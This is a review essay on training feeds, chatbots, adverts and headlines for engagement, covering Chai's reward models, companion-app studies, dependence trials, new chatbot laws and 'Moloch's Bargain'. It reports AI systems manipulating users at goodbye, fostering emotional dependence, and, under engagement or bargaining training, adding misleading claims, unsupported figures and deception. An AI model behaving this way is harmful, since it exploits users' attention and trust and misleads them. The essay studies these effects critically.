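If engagement ranking makes people angrier or more hostile, changing it for a few weeks or months should have some effect. Several teams have tested whether such changes alter affective polarisation, the extent to which people like their own party's supporters more than the other party's.

In the largest early experiments, researchers working with Meta during the 2020 US election gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and in other groups removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, including the removal of reshares, which Facebook's own staff had blamed for spreading angry and false posts. But publishers were still writing for everyone else's feed, so the reshare experiment couldn't show what would happen if they no longer had a reason to seek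 reshares.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the ranking on as well as off. In summer 2023 they paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. It had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or well-being. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these significantly.

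The researchers think the effect is one-sided because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. This could also explain the null results on Facebook, although people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while entertainment accounts supplied 52% and 42%. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend partly on the preferences of the platform's owner, so an engagement reward may not explain the conservative tilt.

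In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For a week, they moved these posts down the feed for some of their 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

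Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reshares or likes. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts, although this doesn't easily explain why political tweets in the 2023 audit were so much angrier in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) suggests that personalisation also contributes. In a controlled experiment, combining it with a reward for engagement increased both polarisation and consumption of ideologically extreme content.

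The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months and assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives designed to be more constructive. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's existing ranking apparently did not maximise the time these users spent there.

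The worse experiences came mainly from two of the alternatives. One added news from credible outlets, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. A third, which moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without a significant loss in reported experience. Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software scored the posts, helped fund that version. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because their browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones and gave people no reason to write different posts.

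## Chai: chatbots selected to keep people talking

A chatbot company can influence every reply its users read, whereas a social media feed can only rank posts that someone has already written. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected replies that kept people talking. The language model it used is tiny and obsolete by 2026 standards, but companies still use the same signals from users.

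### How Chai chose its replies

The team further trained GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion weights, on novels and other literature. They found that ordinary conversational data produced "bland and uninteresting responses". This dullness came from the training text, before anyone had rewarded the model for engagement.

Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the team took its labels from what users did. Their main measure was mean conversation length:

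MCL = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|

Here D is a set of conversations, |D| is how many there are, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C. Three conversations with 3, 5 and 22 user messages have a mean length of 10.

To train a reward model, they labelled each chatbot reply as engaging (1) or not (0). For reply i in a conversation with N replies, the rule was:

y = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and y = 0 if i > N − K

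A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the first four replies in a six-reply conversation get the label 1 and the last two get 0. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and larger values brought no further gain. The team also tried two other labels, one based on whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply and the other on how many stars out of four the user gave.

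The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an even smaller language model. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1. The app used these scores for best-of-N sampling, with four drafts of each reply. Choosing from sixteen drafts instead of four made conversations about 14% longer but needed more computing power. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

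The rule tends to label a reply a failure if it fully answers a question or wishes the user good night, because such a reply will often be one of the last in the conversation. If a reply draws a departing user into two more messages, it counts as a success. People also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the replies, and much of that noise should average out across millions of conversations, but the bias against replies that end a conversation is consistent and would remain.

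### Longer conversations and returning users

Irvine and colleagues compared the same chatbot with and without each reward model on live users. The shorter A/B tests ran for at least twelve hours, and longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 conversations. The retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies in the training data, from 62,000 up to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The gain reached roughly 50%, although about 14 points of this came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

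The paper's abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%. The largest figure in the body is about 54%, which also includes the benefit of switching to a better chatbot. The abstract's other main figure, an increase in retention of more than 30%, comes from a thirty-day test of three reward models. Each row below shows the change compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users still active on day 30 |
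|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether the user would continue produced the largest increase in conversation length but the smallest improvement in retention. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The pattern fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a longer session may mean people want more or only that they find it hard to stop. A user's request for a different reply is closer to a judgement of quality than continuing the conversation is. Retention is still a form of engagement, and people can keep returning to something they wish they used less.

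Star ratings were a weak reward signal because users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

The averages exclude the heaviest use. Chai recorded 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500. A few very long conversations can make an average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues left out any with more than 100 messages. This was statistically reasonable, but it left out the users for whom dependence would be the greatest concern.

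The paper assumes that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back. It shows that using simple signals from users can increase engagement. It doesn't report effects on satisfaction, regret or well-being, or measure whether replies became more alike, so it cannot show whether the chatbot pandered to users or became formulaic.

### What chatbot companies did next

Chai's next published experiment suggests that rewarding engagement can favour variety. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the app pick one of three small models at random to write each reply. Each model could see the whole conversation, so it built on what the others had written. In a thirty-day test with at least 10,000 users per group, the mixture beat each of its component models on engagement. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion weights, on engagement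 and retention. Lu and colleagues credit the more diverse replies, but they did not measure diversity, and again they measured only engagement.

Meta's chatbot characters are the largest documented successor. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in how much each active user engaged. They also predicted whether a user would write back but, unlike Chai, used these predictions only to help choose training examples. They judged the predictions unsafe to use as a direct reward, partly because positive signals were more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. A reward model could predict these signals accurately by detecting romantic role-play, for example, without evaluating the reply.

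The share of replies from Meta's chatbots with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, down from the original model's 68.0%. The chatbots also overused stock phrases, with "OMG" in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%. As with emojis, this was partly because the chatbots copied earlier turns. Removing such phrases from the training data cut their frequency in live use by 60%.

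Other teams chose different signals. *PaRT* (2025) describes a chatbot that raises new topics itself, which lengthened the average conversation from 297 to 362 seconds in a week-long test. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes rewarding a chatbot for replies likely to receive a "love" reaction. These reactions rose by 28%, but the chatbot began ending conversations unnecessarily.

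*SAGE* (2026) describes this kind of optimisation in mental health support. The system repeatedly rewrites the instructions of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and tests the new versions on users. The main measure of success is whether people return the next day. The developers argue that retention is easy to record, that users must come back before treatment can help them, and that people who use Ash more improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. But people who are improving may be more willing to keep using it. Even if use does help, the link between use and improvement could weaken once the system selects instructions that bring people back for other reasons.

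### Replies that make it harder to leave

Chai's labelling rule would reward a chatbot for keeping a user who was about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond at that moment. A goodbye gives the app a clear warning that the user is leaving. In existing chat records, 11% to 23% of conversations contained one, rising to more than half of very long conversations.

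The researchers tested six popular apps by having a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people classified the chatbots' replies to the goodbye. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

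The audit cannot show that engagement rewards caused these replies. Companion apps usually earn more when people stay longer, but a chatbot could also learn to be clingy from romantic fiction or a character's description. Chai had the lowest rate of the five despite its published history of rewarding longer conversations, but its system may have changed by 2025.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, told them to say goodbye, and randomly varied the companion's reply. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people saw a single reply from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

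| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

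All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages after the other replies too. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

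The hint was the most effective tactic, and people who saw it were no more likely to say they would quit than people who got a neutral farewell. A company that tracked only engagement and cancellations might see no reason to remove it. The effect was as large after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. However, the participants were paid and were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and the figures on quitting come from people imagining that they used an app. The experiments don't show how regular users respond when they see the same hint every night.

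Interviews suggest that the pressure to continue isn't confined to goodbyes. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion chatbots described bots that ended each reply with another question. One man told his companion that he felt down, and its reply made him feel better. The conversation could have ended naturally there, but the companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling. Some people will welcome such questions and others will feel coaxed, but message counts don't show the difference.

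### Loneliness, attachment and well-being

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Some of this relief appeared over a week. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than students not assigned one. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

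In the best-known longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could explain both changes.

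People who chatted for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The associations were small, and participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The researchers assigned voice or text at random, so comparing those groups gives better evidence about design. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, yet at the same amount of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent, although this advantage faded among heavier users. The more engaging design was therefore not worse in every respect, but average use was only about five minutes a day, much less than a devoted user of a companion chatbot might chat.

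*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific feature, how strongly a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

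At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points), and at the end they had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship (5.8 points). They gained no detectable benefit in emotional or social health.

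Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". In their study, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern, or one more for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. These are early signs of dependence in the general population, not diagnoses of addiction.

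These results suggest how preference training could create dependence without anyone intending it. Raters usually judge a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing, so their choices overstate how much people will like that warmth a month later. The trial's warmest version put people off, while a moderately warm one scored highest for both engagement and attachment. A company that adjusted warmth only to maximise engagement could therefore end up close to the setting that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that setting.

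Work published in 2026 has not settled the question. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design as Fang and colleagues' trial, reports that AI emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they have not chosen it. This fits the increased demand for companionship that Kirk and colleagues found. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people, but this does not establish a cause. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises research in which users described emotional support and a chance to practise social situations, while their social media posts showed increases in several kinds of distress. The effects probably differ greatly between a person who practises a difficult conversation and one who stops seeing friends.

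### Lawsuits and new laws

Companion apps have many young users. Kommers and Holtzman cite an estimate that Character.AI had 20 to 28 million monthly users in August 2025, about 53% of them under 25. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025, 73% had tried an AI companion, and the most common reason they gave was entertainment.

Lawsuits followed the deaths of some young users, and Kirk and colleagues link these lawsuits to concerns that AI models put continued engagement ahead of safety. Character.ai and Chai have both faced legal disputes. De Freitas and colleagues also asked their participants whether a company deserved to be sued for its chatbot's reply to a goodbye. The reply in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user scored 37 out of 100, while the neutral farewell and the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say each scored 17. The public may therefore object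 much more to hostile wording than to the hint, which keeps people talking longest.

American states have begun to restrict chatbot designs, mainly for children. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to publish annual child safety assessments and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions, which restricts one of the quantities Chai tried to increase.

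New York's governor signed a broader ban on 28 October 2026. It prohibits companies from offering users under 18 chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 for violations. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that companies must also stop chatbots from pretending to be a child's friend, a large part of what companion apps sell.

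Enforcement may be difficult. A chatbot can keep someone talking by hinting that it has one more thing to say, without any emotional bond, so a ban on building dependency may not cover this. The trials by Fang, Kirk and De Freitas and their colleagues all studied adults, so they provide little direct evidence about the children these laws protect. Companies will also have to find out who is under 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that they must offer several ways to check a user's age, including one that doesn't require government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

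## Subject lines, adverts and posts trained to win an audience

Unlike Chai's conversations, which each happened only once, an email subject line or advert goes to thousands of people in the same words, so a company can A/B test the wording itself. This makes it easy to train a model on engagement with short promotional text. Companies with large audiences have used real clicks, while researchers without such audiences have used language models to simulate readers.

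The companies have mostly reported how much engagement rose, not whether the text became less honest or more repetitive. The best-known evidence that it becomes less honest comes from experiments with simulated readers.

### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, emails its users individual posts they might want to read. It used to take each subject line from the opening words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of having ChatGPT write them instead.

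One post's opening words were "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which stop before the reader learns what the petition is for. ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", was more informative, but its click rate was only 56% of the original's. Zeng and colleagues thought it looked like marketing. The unfinished sentence may also have made people curious, much as companion chatbots kept users by hinting that they had one more thing to say.

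In a wider test, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced visits to Nextdoor by 6.5% compared with users' own words. Telling ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without rewriting it cut the loss to 2.8%.

The team then trained a reward model on about 50,000 examples from A/B tests of two subject lines for the same post. They left out posts sent fewer than 300 times and posts where the two click rates were within 10% of each other. ChatGPT's version had won in 40% of the remaining examples. For each new post, the reward model scored both subject lines and Nextdoor sent the one with the higher score. Visits rose to 1% above the original level, while weekly users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

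The reward model predicted the winner only about 67% of the time, but this was enough to make ChatGPT's generally weaker subject lines useful. At its reported error rates, for 100 posts with the same 40–60 split, it would choose ChatGPT's subject line for about 22 posts, and that choice would be correct for about 15 of them. It would keep the user's words, the better default, for the other 78.

Some of ChatGPT's successful subject lines used a more gossipy sentence from the post. One post opened with "Good morning neighbors", but ChatGPT chose a later line about the writer's boyfriend leaving and taking the only car, and more people clicked on it. The new subject line described the post better, but it also advertised a neighbour's misfortune, and we can't tell from clicks which of these attracted readers.

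Stronger optimisation brought no clear benefit. The reward model scored the best of five drafts 42% higher than a single draft, but a live test showed no convincing gain over the simpler choice between two subject lines. A technical difference may have made that test noisier. The team also trained a small language model on the winning subject lines. The reward model scored its output at least as high as users' own words in 84% of cases, but in most of those cases the language model had copied the user's words.

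Zeng and colleagues also expected the reward model to screen out spam-like and misleading subject lines, but reported no test of this. Their live results cover visits, users and revenue, not whether people were glad they had opened the email.

### Why asking for engagement differs from training on it

When someone asks a language model to be engaging, it draws on what its earlier training associated with engaging text. That training may have included human approval, but not clicks from the readers it is now writing for. At Nextdoor, GPT-3.5 without training on the company's data picked the more popular of two subject lines only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A smaller, older model trained on that data was right 67% of the time.

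In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference on a larger scale. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Because popular questions attract more votes, the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They then asked models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write an answer for each level.

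A language model scored all the answers for logic (explicit claims and support), emotion, and expression (including memorable phrasing). Its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100 questions. When the models aimed for higher engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, higher engagement was associated mainly with emotion and expression, and weakly with less explicit reasoning.

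The researchers also tested whether engagement patterns in the models' writing could predict what people had voted for. They trained a predictor on the AI-written answers and used it to pick the most popular answer from sets of four real answers to the same question. It was right 24–26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When each model saw one real answer from the target level before writing, the figure rose to 28–32%.

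Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) also found a link between emotion and engagement when they analysed 226,775 videos for *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. Videos that used logical arguments, the most common approach, got fewer likes per view, while those that used emotional and moral appeals got more. Neither study shows that emotion caused the extra engagement. On question sites, for example, an early answer or one by a well-known author may get more votes whatever its style.

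Companies may not need to train on engagement to fix over-explaining. Zhang and colleagues removed over-explained passages from AI-written answers and had a model replace them with more natural text that kept the facts and the point of view. This closed about 54% of the measured gap between AI-written and real answers. People preferred the revised answers to matched real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, though they more often judged the real ones to be human-written. The researchers did not post the revised answers to see how many votes they would get.

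An orderly, over-explained answer is therefore poor evidence that a company has optimised its chatbot for engagement, because a model may write this way when it has never learned what readers respond to.

### Meta's adverts

Nextdoor used its reward model to choose between finished subject lines, whereas Meta used one to change the weights of the model that wrote its advert text. Facebook advertisers can write an advert, ask a language model for variations, and run up to five versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model called AdLlama for this feature.

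Advertisers had often tested several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Meta's records of these tests supplied about seven million pairs of texts, each viewed at least 2,000 times. After training on these pairs, a reward model picked the text with the higher click rate in 57% of new pairs. That is only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that wording has a modest or unpredictable effect once the image and audience are fixed.

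Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the language model for high scores from this reward model, with a penalty for long adverts and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The same method can use any numerical score, such as a rating of how funny a joke is.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model that imitated selected adverts. The click rate across all the adverts they created was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the older model, a relative gain of 6.7% (plausible range roughly 1% to 13%). Advertisers with AdLlama created no more adverts than the others, but they used 18.5% more variations of them.

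Both groups had a language model, so the test doesn't show that AdLlama wrote better than the advertisers themselves. Part of the gain may have come from the extra variations rather than better writing, because Facebook's software favours whichever versions perform best.

Jiang and colleagues saw overoptimisation during training. The reward model's scores kept rising, but after a certain point the adverts became irrelevant or repetitive. They chose an earlier version of AdLlama with the help of a second reward model and a small set of human judgements. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, had a similar problem with a headline generator. They rewarded it for writing headlines that resembled those that drew many comments, and it produced unnatural phrases until they balanced the reward with imitation of ordinary text.

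Clicks stood in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Advertisers had to approve each variation, which probably stopped some false claims, but advertisers have less reason to reject an exaggeration that sells. Jiang and colleagues, who all worked at Meta during the project, did not report whether the adverts became less accurate. They list creativity and the variety of adverts across Facebook as future work.

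### How "shocking" took over the headlines

*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes training language models on 32,487 A/B tests from Upworthy, a website that tried out several headlines for each article. Training with direct preference optimisation made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of the same research, the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. The trained model's vocabulary also narrowed, with many less common words disappearing.

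This training produced both pandering and formula. If exaggeration attracts clicks, that explains the pandering. The repetition probably arises because the reward scores each headline separately. If "shocking" adds a few clicks to almost any headline, training will push the model to use it almost every time, because no headline loses points for repeating a word from the previous twenty. Readers who saw all the headlines would soon tire of the word, but the old tests can't measure that.

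Noise in the data may make the problem worse. In one of Sudhir's examples, two headlines were tested for an article about the death penalty. The first received 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the second 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the second's 38% higher click rate to its framing, but a difference of seven clicks could easily be chance. From data like these, a model can more easily learn that a word helps slightly across thousands of tests than learn why one headline suited one article.

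In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) propose having a language model suggest why one headline beat another, checking which reasons hold up, and using those to guide training. Sudhir reports that this preserved the vocabulary, produced headlines people preferred, and performed much better with only a quarter of the tests. The method still rewards engagement, so the "shocking" headlines were not an inevitable result of training on clicks.

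*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) similarly treats clickbait as legitimate ways of attracting attention taken too far. Its system has settings that let an editor choose how far to go.

### Audiences made of equations

Real clicks require a large audience and time to collect them. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, replaced the audience with a simulated social network. Each user has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and software gives each post a position on the same scale. A user engages if the post is close enough to their opinion, and the post then reaches that user's followers. The model that writes the posts receives the reward

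R = √(f × n),

where n is the number of users who engage and f is a readability score. The readability formula gives higher scores to more complex text, so it is a crude measure of good writing.

Suppose ten people see a post, and each engages only if it is within 0.2 of their own opinion. Seven have an opinion of 0.2 and three have an opinion of 0.8. A post at 0.2 engages seven people, a post at 0.8 engages three, and a neutral post at 0.5 engages nobody. As expected, the trained model learned to match the tone of its posts to the opinions in the network.

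This shows that reinforcement learning can lead a model to pander, but the simulation assumed that people engage only with what they agree with. Real users also reply to posts that annoy them, as BuzzFeed found, so a model trained on real replies might learn to provoke people instead.

### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that training language models to compete for customers, voters or likes makes them less honest and more harmful. They used language models as the audience, which allowed less predictable reactions.

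They tested two open models with eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

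For each training item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people who each explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would say about the messages. The trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The results that follow are for text feedback.

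| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| | | Numbers not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
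| | | Numbers not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten harm rates rose despite the instruction to stay faithful. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing figures absent from the article rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post about a bombing in Quetta said 80 people had died, while the article said at least 78.

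El and Zou call these unsupported numbers "disinformation", but their detector checked only whether a message contained quantities that the source did not. It would miss a serious lie that contained no number and flag a harmless rounded figure. Populist language, such as "take back", isn't necessarily dishonest either.

### How strong the evidence is

The percentages in the paper's abstract make the changes sound larger than they were. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The abstract also combines results from different tests. For elections, the 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that test. The social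 media figures, however, come from a single model and training method.

Llama's result on social media contradicts the general claim, because Llama won more often while adding fewer unsupported numbers. It started with far more of them than Qwen, and after text feedback both were at around 5%. Perhaps the simulated readers preferred a certain amount of specific detail, and training moved both models towards it.

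The choice of audience mattered too. GPT-4o mini's characters came from short biographies and included film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the study with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Both models again won more often, and misleading sales claims and populist language again increased. But on average, the rate of unsupported numbers in campaign messages did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, unsupported numbers rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

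The harm detector is also a model. El and Zou compared its judgements with human ones on 20 examples of each harm. The detector and the humans agreed on 18 examples for four of the harms and on 16 for encouraging unsafe acts. Such a small check can't rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, which is as large as several of the rates in the table. A constant error rate wouldn't create an increase in measured harm, but one that rose as the writing became more promotional would.

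Only Llama's gain in sales was tested on people. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for up to 25 products each, and the participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, though each person made many of them. The result supports using simulated customers to predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people liked the misleading ones or would have bought the products.

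The study also can't show whether competition caused the harms, because El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Any further training might make a model less faithful to its source. In one sales test, Qwen's win rate barely moved (0.08 points), yet its rate of misleading claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, which is hard to explain as a side effect of winning more often.

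Even where both rose, the harms can't explain most of the gains. An extra 3.1% of Qwen's social media posts contained unsupported numbers. Even if every one of them had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. "Bargain" may therefore be the wrong word, because a company that removed the flagged posts should keep more than half of its gain.

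### Related tests, and customers that are software

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) later tested a similar idea in bargaining, without repeating the earlier experiment. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gain when bargaining. The model became less honest, even though they never rewarded deception and did penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. Lying can directly improve the price in a negotiation, so the link between reward and dishonesty is easier to see here than in a social media post.

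*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines models acting for businesses, for example when a customer is owed a refund. In the second model tested, training that favoured the business raised the rate of deception from 21% to 23–25%, while training that favoured honesty lowered it to 17–18%. The paper calls this directional evidence rather than a confirmed replication.

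If such effects are real, few practical barriers would stop them from spreading. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single chip. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

Simulated customers may also become more realistic as people ask AI assistants to shop for them. El and Zou point out that the real audience would then be a language model too. An assistant that checks each pitch against the product's specifications would give sellers little reason to invent details, but one that reads only the pitches could be misled as easily as the simulated customers.

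## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

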